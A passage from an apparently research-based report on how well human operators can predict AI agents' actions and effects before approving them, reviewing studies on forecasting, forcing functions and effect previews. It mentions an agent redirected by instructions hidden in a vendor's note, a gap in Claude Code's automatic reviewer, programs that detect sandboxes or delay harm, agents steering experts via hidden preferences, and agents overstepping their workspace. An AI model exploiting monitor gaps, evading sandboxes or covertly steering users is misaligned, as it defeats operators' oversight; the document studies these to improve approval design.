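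Popowski and colleagues argue that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient for accurate prediction. The evidence is weaker for alignment than for availability and compactness, because alignment is close to being another name for predictability. If a person and an algorithm apply an idea differently, the person's predictions will suffer. Five of the algorithms also failed the alignment condition because the researchers had added random noise, which nobody could have predicted. The results for availability and compactness are also easier to apply to agents, because telling people about an unfamiliar rule can make it available. For example, few operators would guess that Claude Code's automatic reviewer doesn't check edits to files inside the project, but anyone who has been told can use that fact.

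The test was also easier than ordinary use in that each pair contained posts the algorithm had ranked very differently, so participants never had to compare posts with similar rankings. They had only about twenty minutes to learn an algorithm that never changed, whereas regular users have months to learn but must cope with updates.

### A wrong theory that works

Popowski and colleagues also asked participants to describe how they thought their algorithm worked. Participants predicted 97.5% of the algorithm's choices if their description matched it completely, and an average of 55% if their description was completely wrong. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched completely or strongly, and even with the five most predictable algorithms, about half did.

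About 8% of all participants scored at least 80% even though their theory matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Since only 133 people had a good theory, at least four in ten of those who scored 80% or more must have misunderstood their algorithm. Their theories happened to agree with it on the posts in the experiment. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns had near-perfect scores because they ranked posts of a certain age lower. In another group, someone who always chose the shorter post got 87% right, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Less toxic posts also tended to be better written, so a participant who looked only for politeness could agree with the writing-quality algorithm 85% of the time.

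A mistaken theory of this kind fails when the operator's rule and the agent's actual rule give different answers. For example, an operator might think the agent looks for customers who have stopped doing business with the company, when it looks only at the date of their last login. Both rules give the same answer for most customers, so the operator could predict the agent's choices for months without a mistake. But the rules disagree about customers who pay by annual invoice and never log in, and the company most needs to keep their records. A high score on a forecasting test built from past cases is therefore not enough to show that an operator should be trusted with unusual ones.

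### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

People also have trouble predicting systems they set up themselves. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot. Before talking to it, they rated how they expected it to behave on eight scales, such as from sycophantic to honest and from serious to funny. Karny and colleagues treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits and found that participants had misjudged 11 of the 15 traits they could analyze. Participants expected the chatbot to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging, truthful and honest than measurements showed it to be.

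Those measurements came from the numerical activity inside a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, not from what the chatbot said. To measure empathy, the researchers recorded this activity while the model answered the same questions under compassionate and under detached instructions. The difference between the average activity in the two conditions gave them a direction representing empathy. They then scored each participant's instructions by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction after it processed them. The method worked well for some traits, but for the tendency to make things up it explained only about a third of the variation in a validation test.

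This makes it hard to say how wrong the participants were. Their ratings rose and fell with the scores on every trait, so they had a fair idea of which instructions would produce a warmer chatbot. They misjudged the level, but the comparison of levels is doubtful. A top score meant that the instructions were as extreme as ones written to express the trait as strongly as possible, while a participant who gave a rating of 9 out of 10 probably just meant "very". The count of 11 also overstates the number of separate errors, since any answer that rated the chatbot as too honest also rated it as not sycophantic enough. The study suggests that people are optimistic, but it can't show how often they would be surprised in conversation.

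About half of the participants then saw a circular chart of the predicted traits. Karny and colleagues didn't ask for new trait predictions afterward, so we can't tell from the study whether the chart made people more accurate. After the conversation, people who had seen the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behavior than those who hadn't. They trusted the chatbot somewhat more (5.60 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.13) and rated the chart as very helpful. In a tool for approving agent actions, extra trust without better predictions would be worrying, because it makes people readier to approve.

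### From one output to many steps

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supervising an agent, because participants predicted a series of actions. They watched a character make 20 moves in a simple grid game with walls and colored blocks, then predicted its next five. The character was a human player in one experiment and a program following one of ten scripts in another. Jha and colleagues used people's predictions as a benchmark for their own prediction algorithm, and report that its accuracy didn't differ significantly from people's.

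The results varied by task. When the character was a human player, people were much better than the algorithm at predicting purposeful behavior, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The algorithm was better at predicting some repetitive rules, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down. This roughly fits Popowski and colleagues' theory, since a goal comes readily to mind and unites many separate moves. It is mildly encouraging for people who supervise agents, because they usually set the goal themselves.

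Still, none of these experiments tested how well people predict a current agent using real tools, and their accuracy figures don't carry over to that task. Popowski and colleagues' participants chose between two posts, and the character in the grid game had six possible actions. An agent with command-line access can do almost anything a programmer can. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an operator predicted each step with 85% accuracy, and errors at different steps were independent, the chance of predicting ten steps in a row would be about 20%. With 97.5% accuracy per step, the chance of predicting twenty in a row would still be only about 60%. Real errors aren't independent, and an operator can mispredict a step and still foresee the final result, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly accuracy can fall.

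A feed algorithm only ranks the posts it receives, but an agent's behavior also depends on what it finds while it works. In the invoice example, the agent changed course because of instructions hidden in a vendor's note. Even an operator who understood the agent perfectly might not have predicted this without knowing what the note contained. Predicting what an agent will do over many steps therefore also requires predicting the effects of its actions.

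The easiest way to predict an agent's actions is to assume it will do what the user asked. This assumption is right so often that an operator who relies on it will look like an excellent forecaster. It fails when the agent oversteps or misunderstands the request, which are the cases that approval exists to catch. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by making half of their examples model errors, but errors are rarer in an operator's ordinary work. Popowski and colleagues add that predicting a system's errors may require knowledge of how it works inside, which their participants didn't need.

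Two of the weaknesses these studies found in people's predictions seem likely to affect operators too, since neither depends on the number of steps. People expect a system that has done one thing well to do related things well, and a persuasive explanation can make them more confident without making them much more accurate. Both are reasons to keep standing permissions narrow. A rule that allows every Python program, for example, relies on a prediction that none of these studies shows people can make well.

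## How well can people predict what an action will cause?

The best evidence on how well people can predict an action's effects comes from studies of programmers, business students and economists who weren't supervising AI agents. In the software studies, people were mostly right about the effects they named, and their main error was leaving effects out.

### Why the command is not enough

A command's effect depends partly on hidden state, meaning facts about the system that the command doesn't mention. In the database example, the annual invoices are hidden state because the command doesn't mention the table that contains them.

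Other processes, such as the nightly backup job, also act on whatever the command has changed. *Impact Analysis*, Jönsson and Lindvall's textbook chapter on predicting what a software change will affect, explains why such connections are hard to see. The parts of a web application often have few direct links and interact mainly by reading and writing the same database, which several systems may share. A programmer who finds no mention of billing in the website's code could still break billing by deleting a customer's record from the shared database.

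Some effects are hard to foresee because they come late. If an agent switches off the automatic renewal of a website's security certificate, the site will work normally until the certificate expires, perhaps two months later. Others result from several actions that each look harmless, as when the agent in the invoice example copied rows into a file and then asked to email it.

An attacker may also control part of what the action uses. An operator who approves the installation of a software package is predicting the contents of a package that a stranger wrote and may change tomorrow. Most hidden facts are hidden by accident, so operators can expect to discover more of them as they get to know a system. But an attacker picks contents that the operator won't expect, so a good record on ordinary actions is weak evidence of safety.

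Listing everything an action could reach doesn't solve the problem. Jönsson and Lindvall draw a system of six parts, with arrows showing which parts directly affect which others. When they follow the arrows, every part eventually affects every other, so an operator using such a list would get a warning about the whole system every time.

### What Ericsson's developers left out

*How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change* (Lindvall and Sandahl, 1998) followed a commercial project for four years. As part of their normal work, the developers predicted which parts of the program they would have to change to meet new requirements. According to Jönsson and Lindvall, the company was the telecom firm Ericsson, which used the predictions to estimate costs and decide what to build. The developers predicted changes to 30 of the program's 136 classes, or units of code. All 30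 changed, and so did 64 that they had not predicted.

The developers were right about every class they said would change, but they missed about two-thirds of the classes that did. For single requirements, up to seven times as many classes changed as they had predicted. They were right about 72 of the 136 classes, or 53%, including those they correctly left off the list. Predicting that every class would change would have been right for about 69%.

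These developers were predicting their own future work, not what would go wrong, and they could later choose to build a feature differently. Even so, the pattern is a problem for a prediction requirement. If a company checked only whether the effects an operator wrote down came true, these developers would have received perfect scores. Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers were unaware of their own strengths and weaknesses at predicting change. Jönsson and Lindvall suggest also asking for a worst-case prediction, but warn that such predictions cover so much of the system that developers often can't believe them.

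Experience may not make people better at predicting effects. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002), in *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, studied 54 programmers who maintained software at a Norwegian company. Before each programmer started a task, the researchers asked whether they knew how to do it, and treated a confident yes as a prediction that there would be no major unexpected problems. Such problems occurred in 18 of the 54 tasks. One common problem was that a change had unexpected effects elsewhere in the program.

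The programmers' predictions were right for 31 of the 54 tasks, fewer than the 36 they would have got right by always predicting "no major problems". Their confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks would go wrong. The published counts imply that major problems occurred in 10 of the 33 tasks they felt sure about and in 8 of the other 21.

Programmers who knew an application well ran into fewer unexpected problems, but they weren't measurably better at predicting them. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Jørgensen and Sjøberg also tested a crude rule that predicted problems for any task involving 75 or more lines of code. It was slightly more accurate than the programmers, but the comparison was unfair because the rule used the task's final size, which the programmers couldn't know in advance. Jørgensen and Sjøberg suspect that the programmers hadn't learned to predict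 problems because they rarely got useful feedback on their predictions.

### When nothing is hidden

People also mispredict some effects even when they have all the facts. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students in a course at MIT a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. Nearly all the students could read the graph, as 96% correctly identified when the most people entered and 95% when the most people left. But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and only 31% when it was emptiest.

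Finding the minute when the store is fullest takes no arithmetic. The store fills up as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest where the lines for arrivals and departures cross. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, which is when the crowd was growing fastest rather than when it was largest.

Cronin and colleagues tried several remedies with other groups of students. Simpler data, tables and plain text didn't reliably help. Neither did replacing the store with a bathtub, although only 13 people were in that group. In another experiment, the researchers told students which answers were wrong and let them leave early once all their answers were right. On their first attempt, five of 32 students identified the minute when the most people were in the store. Only four of the remaining 27 did so on their second.

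Operators face the same problem whenever something builds up. Suppose a program writes 10 gigabytes of logs a day to a server's disk and a cleanup job removes 6. The disk is nearly full, so the agent proposes cutting the logs to 8 gigabytes a day. The disk will keep filling at half the speed, but an operator who reasons like most of these students will expect it to start emptying.

People make a different mistake when effects are delayed. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) analyzed a board game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain, and deliveries take several weeks. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. Yet players ran out of beer and then had far too much, and orders at the brewery rose to an average peak of 32 cases a week.

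The 44 players in the 11 games with reliable records included students and senior executives. Their teams' costs averaged ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule. The rule was a demanding standard because Sterman had tuned it on the same game. The players also couldn't discuss their plans, and only the retailer saw what customers were buying.

But each player kept a written record of their own orders, and most still failed to allow for beer that was on its way. Sterman fitted a model to their decisions and estimated that, on average, they took account of only about a third of it. An operator could make the same mistake by approving a second batch of servers because the first hasn't started up yet. Most players also blamed outside events for the swings that their own orders had caused.

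### When someone else names the outcome

Behavioral scientists have done better at forecasting the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 different incentives, some of them financial. The work was quickly pressing the A and B keys on a keyboard, as Pope (2017) explains in *Devin G. Pope says expert advice isn't always better*.

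The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with the setting did not correlate with accuracy. The experts as a group beat the non-experts on most measures, but not at ranking the incentives from most to least effective. DellaVigna and Pope report that these findings surprised the forecasters. A company therefore shouldn't rely on its engineers' hunches about which of them would forecast best.

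For a serious action, a company could ask several people to predict the effects and average their answers. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't supply a fact that none of them knows. If five operators all wrongly believe that the backup will survive the night, averaging their predictions won't correct the mistake. It would be more useful to ask someone from another department, such as billing, who may know something the operators don't.

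The academics also had an advantage that operators usually lack. They knew the result would be a number of key presses, so they only had to estimate that number. Ericsson's developers had to work out for themselves which classes would be affected, and they did this poorly.

### Tests that could not find the fault

An operator who is unsure about an effect can sometimes run a test, but the test may miss it. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the 36 participants completed 71 tasks in which the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants handed over the code without fixing the defect in 43 of those tasks.

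In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required. But they tested for a relevant risk and produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks, and they misread that evidence in five of those.

One task was to calculate the balance on a member's account, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this error, nor would a sensible test of canceled charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero. But a participant had to suspect a problem with refunds before thinking of that test.

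After each task, participants rated how confident they were that the code met every requirement, from 1 to 5. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they hadn't. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% of the defects in the second half, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence was still nearly as high after failures (3.9) as after successes (4.2). The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest.

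Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference, so a company shouldn't treat it as a qualification for approving agents' actions.

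The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. People might check more carefully when their own company's data is at risk, but that helps only if they check the right part of the system.

A rule that relies on operators' forecasts works best on people who know what they don't know. It would stop an operator who realizes that they don't know how the backup works, and who can then leave that part of the forecast blank and go and ask. But an operator who wrongly believes that the backup keeps old copies will write a clear forecast with a high probability, and the software will accept it.

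In the Norwegian figures, a rule that let programmers start only the tasks they felt sure about would have held up 21 tasks, 13 of which ran into no major problems. It would also have let through 10 of the 18 tasks that did run into major problems. A company therefore needs some check on forecasts other than the forecaster's confidence.

### What practitioners consider instead

People who use agents at work often ask how much harm an action could do, which is an easier question than what it will cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. Most were also more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment (82%) or with clearly limited access (81%). Most were less willing to let an agent delete files (69%)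 or to approve a request that didn't fit the task (67%).

Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. One was wary of deletion requests and, when a deletion was justified, preferred to do it personally. This person also relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts state whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it.

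These shortcuts are sensible, but they still depend on predictions. If an agent can reach only a disposable copy of a database, the operator doesn't need to foresee everything a command might do to it. But "I can undo this" is a prediction about the backup, and in the database example it is true for only ten hours. Reading a file also seems safe, but reading the vendor's note in the invoice example was not.

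The survey also suggests that practitioners are overconfident in their understanding of agents. Of the 115 respondents, 73% said that they fully understood the agent's behavior, yet 63% doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result and got a different one. A second gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Volunteers reported all of this themselves, so it is better evidence of what practitioners think they consider than of what they do when a prompt appears.

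### Which effects people can forecast

People seem able to forecast a direct and immediate effect on something they know well, particularly when the question names the effect. For example, an operator who can read database commands can say roughly how many customer records a command will delete. Many indirect effects also become easy to forecast once someone supplies a missing fact. Most operators who knew that a nightly job overwrites the backup at two in the morning would see that they had until then to restore the deleted records.

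People can have the relevant facts and still mispredict effects that accumulate or arrive late. The MIT students had every number they needed, and the beer game players had their own order sheets. For a filling disk or a queue of pending orders, a short calculation is safer than an operator's intuition. Neither experience nor arithmetic will reveal what an attacker has put in a package, so somebody has to inspect the package or limit what it can do once it runs.

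Omissions are the hardest errors to correct, because people can't look up a fact they have no reason to suspect. To answer the obvious question for a forecast form, "What else will this change?", operators would need the skill that Ericsson's developers lacked.

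## Does committing to a prediction first improve the decision?

Making people think before they accept an AI's advice has improved their decisions in some experiments and made no detectable difference in others. These experiments dealt with advice, writing plans and data analysis. None required people to predict the effects of an agent's action before approving it, so they are only indirect evidence about such a requirement.

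### What a written forecast could change

Suppose the company with the customer database hides the agent's description until the operator has written down what the command will do. The operator can see the table name and the date condition, but not how many records match. To estimate that number, they have to think about which customers the command will affect. If they guess 3,000 and the agent's description then gives 12,000, they have a reason to ask who the other 9,000 are.

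An operator who read the message first would probably have found 12,000 plausible. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift toward the first number or opinion they see. Experience doesn't reliably prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices influenced them as much as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it.

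A written forecast also makes surprises easier to notice. People easily persuade themselves that they expected whatever happened, which is harder to do with a dated record of their prediction. In Tang and colleagues' study of manipulative web pages, supervisors mostly stepped in when the agent surprised them, and operators are less likely to be surprised if they had no particular expectation.

An operator who doesn't know about the nightly job will still predict the wrong effects, and writing the prediction down prevents harm only if something contradicts it before the command runs.

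### When forcing people to think works

A forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept a recommendation. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). For instance, a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

Explanations don't appear to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suspected that people rarely analyze each suggestion and instead form a general habit of following or ignoring the AI. Their paper, *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice and compared three such designs with ordinary explanations in an online experiment with 199 people. According to a later summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), the designs withheld information or made people commit to a judgment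 before they saw the AI's recommendation.

The forcing designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But according to the research summary site Empirical Economics of AI, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning motivation to do effortful thinking. Because the main result combines several designs, it doesn't show how much committing first contributed.

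Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment that more closely resembled an approval prompt. It tested computer security dialogs that temporarily blocked a risky action to draw attention to it. People who saw these dialogs were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. However, the dialogs could draw attention only to information they contained, and the prompt in the database example contains nothing about the backup.

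Forcing functions also failed in a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports*, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with the help of AI recommendations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some researchers have found that forcing functions make automation bias worse.

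Changing the wording of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment on mental health emergencies. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions remained unbiased. An approval prompt could likewise show that a command deletes 12,000 records from the live database, without the agent's opinion that they are safe to delete.

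### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI plans, which list the steps a system proposes to take. In their experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with AI help. The system produced a plan and a draft, and most participants had to answer short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft.

Ghosh and colleagues compared four groups. One had to identify what the plan took for granted, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds of question, and a control group answered none. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to people's mental load. The what-if questions reduced it less, although participants thought they were more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two may be "ineffective or even detrimental".

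This result is awkward for a prediction requirement, because the what-if questions were the ones that asked for predictions. They concerned an imagined change to a plan for a piece of writing, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of what a real command will do. Still, it suggests a better question for the forecast form. An operator who writes "95% chance that we can restore the records tomorrow" has given a forecast that nobody can check until then. If the form also asks what has to be true for that to happen, the operator may write that the backup must still contain the records, which they can check today.

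Another experiment separated the effect of a warning from the effect of having to respond to it. In *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for example toward a particular brand. Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations. Warnings that appeared as the chatbot tried to steer them reduced this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which didn't differ reliably from either of the other figures.

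With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing was useless, let alone harmful. Participants were also reacting to a warning, whereas an operator would write a forecast before seeing anyone else's view. But the result does show that interrupting people and making them type doesn't guarantee a benefit. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message, even though the plain warnings changed what people chose, so what people can put into words may be a poor measure of how well they decide.

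### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) questions the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The post accompanies a randomized trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code to analyze data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory program had raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand or end it.

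*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices in the analysis that had no single right answer. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or changes in those levels over time. They also had to decide whether to study all member farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production.

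For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent received a hidden instruction to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, it was also told not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Another coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation.

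Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The options' merits can't explain this, because a coin had picked them. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates in their analysis plan:

| What the agent's preference might change | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The option chosen in an analytical decision | 72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
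| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% describe the same result. On average, participants chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favored it and 14% of the time when the agent favored the alternative, a difference of 72 points.

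The agent's preference on the final recommendation had no statistically reliable direct effect, but by then the earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately afterward, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Someone who had carefully considered a good argument might repeat it too, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether people were persuaded or just went along. But this is a problem for any rule that tests understanding by asking for an explanation,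 because an operator can explain an action fluently and correctly just by repeating what the agent told them an hour earlier.

Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, KIberblick reports, so confidence didn't help identify them. Research experience, education and trust in AI didn't reliably change the effect either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in data analysis. Operators who know their own company's systems well might resist the agent's influence more.

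The agent also made the work better. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Withholding the agent's knowledge from operators to protect their independence could therefore do more harm than good.

Ordinary agents tend to repeat the same choices even though they have no hidden instruction to favor one side. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If several operators consult the same agent and then agree, their agreement may mostly reflect the agent's usual choice.

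### People who had already taken a side

The most directly relevant result comes from participants who had taken a position before the agent disagreed with it. They switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. This was 53 points more than when the agent agreed with them, which implies a switch rate of about 7% in that case.

This result probably rests on very few decisions. Fifty people made four choices each, and in 77% of those 200 decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. (This is not the same 77% as the share of people who repeated its arguments.) That leaves about 46 decisions in which someone could have taken a side first, and the coin flip would have set the agent against them in roughly half. The 60% may therefore describe only about two dozen decisions, some of them by the same people.

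Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their analysis plan after 17 of the 50 participants had started. The late registration matters little for the main result, which is very large and follows directly from the coin flips. It matters more for switching, because there were so few cases that a different definition of "taking a side" could noticeably change the answer. Registering the plan before the study began would have fixed that definition.

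Committing first may still have offered some protection in the trial, since the agent's preference moved choices by 53 points among analysts who had taken a side and by 72 points overall. But the analysts chose whether to speak first, and those who did may have known or cared more about the question. To find out whether committing helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to write down a view before hearing from the agent. A remark in a chat is also a weaker commitment than a recorded forecast, since nobody asked these analysts to explain why they had changed their minds.

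In a larger experiment, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in financial and emotional decisions, consult an AI advisor and rate the options again. Some of the advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisors shifted preferences toward worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, and that most people still called them helpful. Rating the options first didn't prevent this shift, but since everyone did it, this experiment also can't show whether people would have been swayed more without it.

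Forcing people to commit to a prediction might matter most for those who would otherwise form no view. In 39% of decisions in the Anthropic trial, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A prediction requirement would at least have made them write something down before they heard the agent's case.

### When to ask for the forecast

The trial suggests that a forecast at the final approval prompt may come too late, because smaller choices have largely determined the outcome by then. In the database example, the important choice came when the agent decided that "unused" meant no login for two years. An operator who had to predict at that point which kinds of customers would be on the list might have thought of those who pay by annual invoice. By the final prompt at four in the afternoon, the definition had become a date condition in a command, and the operator checked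 only that the command matched the definition.

Operators should also make their forecast before they hear the agent's argument. Hiding the agent's last message achieves little if the operator has been talking to the agent all afternoon and already thinks of the records as "unused". For a serious action, the company could ask a colleague who hasn't read the conversation to make the forecast. The colleague would need the exact command, the user's original request and access to information about the system that the agent didn't write. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest an easier change, which is for agents to ask for the user's view first or present the strongest argument for each option.

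Even a good question can fail if it comes at a bad moment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research which found that people disregard warnings much less often when they appear at a quiet moment than when they interrupt another task. An agent can wait until the operator has finished writing an email before asking about deleting old records.

*AI Watchdog* also cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less work than solving the problem alone. An operator who needs twenty minutes to find the backup schedule will be tempted to guess. A display of the action's effects could make checking easier, but operators can copy it if they see it before writing a prediction.

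### When the forecast and the agent disagree

The analysts in the trial often gave way to a preference chosen by coin flip. But an operator can also make the opposite mistake by holding too firmly to the original forecast. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that access to these predictions didn't improve their performance on average. They conclude that unless people can correct such errors, it is usually better to assign a case either to a human or to the AI than to a human with AI help.

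In the database example, a rule that the operator's forecast always takes precedence could do real damage. Suppose the operator has written that there is a 95% chance the records can be restored tomorrow, and the agent then correctly reports that the backup copies the live database at two every morning. An operator who has just committed to a forecast in writing may be reluctant to admit that the agent is right.

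The analysts' choices had no correct answer, so neither side could prove the other wrong. But somebody can settle a disagreement about a backup by looking at the schedule. The operator should wait to approve the action until they have checked the disputed fact against a source other than the agent, such as the backup settings or the colleague who maintains them. The operator can then revise the forecast, but the company should keep the original and record what evidence changed it, which can't be just the agent's explanation. If nobody can settle the question that afternoon, the action can wait another day, because the customer records have sat untouched for two years.

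Operators may also give too much weight to agreement with the agent. The radiologists treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent, so they counted the same evidence twice when both drew on it. An operator would make the same error by treating the agent's agreement about the backup as independent confirmation when both had relied on the same outdated page in the company handbook. Agarwal and colleagues also gave radiologists contextual information about each case, which improved their performance on average, unlike the AI's predictions. The equivalent for the operator would be the current backup schedule.

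## Can the system show the effects instead?

The approval prompt could have shown the operator the backup schedule if the software had looked it up. In an effect preview, the software shows what an action would change before the action runs. This leaves the operator with less to predict, but how much less depends on the method, since some previews only restate the action and others come from a trial run.

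### From exact arguments to a trial run

The simplest preview shows an action's exact arguments, such as the recipient and full text of an email. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied with one task because the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. This kind of preview shows most of an email's direct effect, but much less of what a command like `make clean` will do, because that depends on a file in the project.

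When an agent edits a file, the software can show the old lines next to the new ones without running anything. This comparison might show that a time limit will fall from 30 seconds to 3, but it won't show that a slow payment service will then start to fail.

Some programs also offer a dry run, which lists what they would do without doing it. For the customer database, the software could use the delete command's conditions to list the matching records. The operator would see that 12,000 records match and, if the list included payment methods, that some of these customers pay by annual invoice. But an operator who relies on a dry run has to trust whoever wrote the program, since a malicious program could list harmless steps and then take different ones.

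Running the real command in an isolated copy of the system, called a sandbox, avoids that problem. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a tool that does this for coding agents. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files the command reads and changes and which connections it attempts. Caper condenses the recording, typically from 62.5 kilobytes to about 0.9, and passes it to a second AI model, the approver. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. In one test, the user asked for a routine database update, but the command also deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 kilobytes to 20, and the approver blocked the command.

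A sandbox shows what a command does in one run of a few seconds on a copy of the system. Wu and colleagues warn that a program may behave differently at another time or in another environment, and that an attacker could write one that detects the sandbox or delays its harm. The nightly backup job causes the same problem without an attacker. A trial deletion at four in the afternoon would show 12,000 records gone and the backup untouched, because the backup job would not run until that night.

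*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that lets the agent work but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes a malicious package, which reads the user's private login key and alters their settings. An ordinary prompt would show only the build command. The file system lets the user see and discard the altered settings, but the user can't take back a key the package has already sent to someone. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks the paper analyzed, so its file system also asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

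### An approved auditor and a forbidden file

In the invoice example, the exact arguments look harmless, and a sandbox would record only an attempt to send report.csv to the auditor, which the operator expects. To see the problem, the operator has to connect the raw invoice rows in the file's history with the user's original restriction to summary totals.

Hossain and colleagues designed a display for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It relies on a monitor that records every tool call. When the agent writes a file, the monitor lists everything the agent read to make it, and the ancestors of those sources, as the file's ancestors. This rule is deliberately cautious, so a file counts as a descendant of the invoice rows even if it contains only one number calculated from them. Legitimate totals come from the same rows, so the record also has to show what the agent did with the rows.

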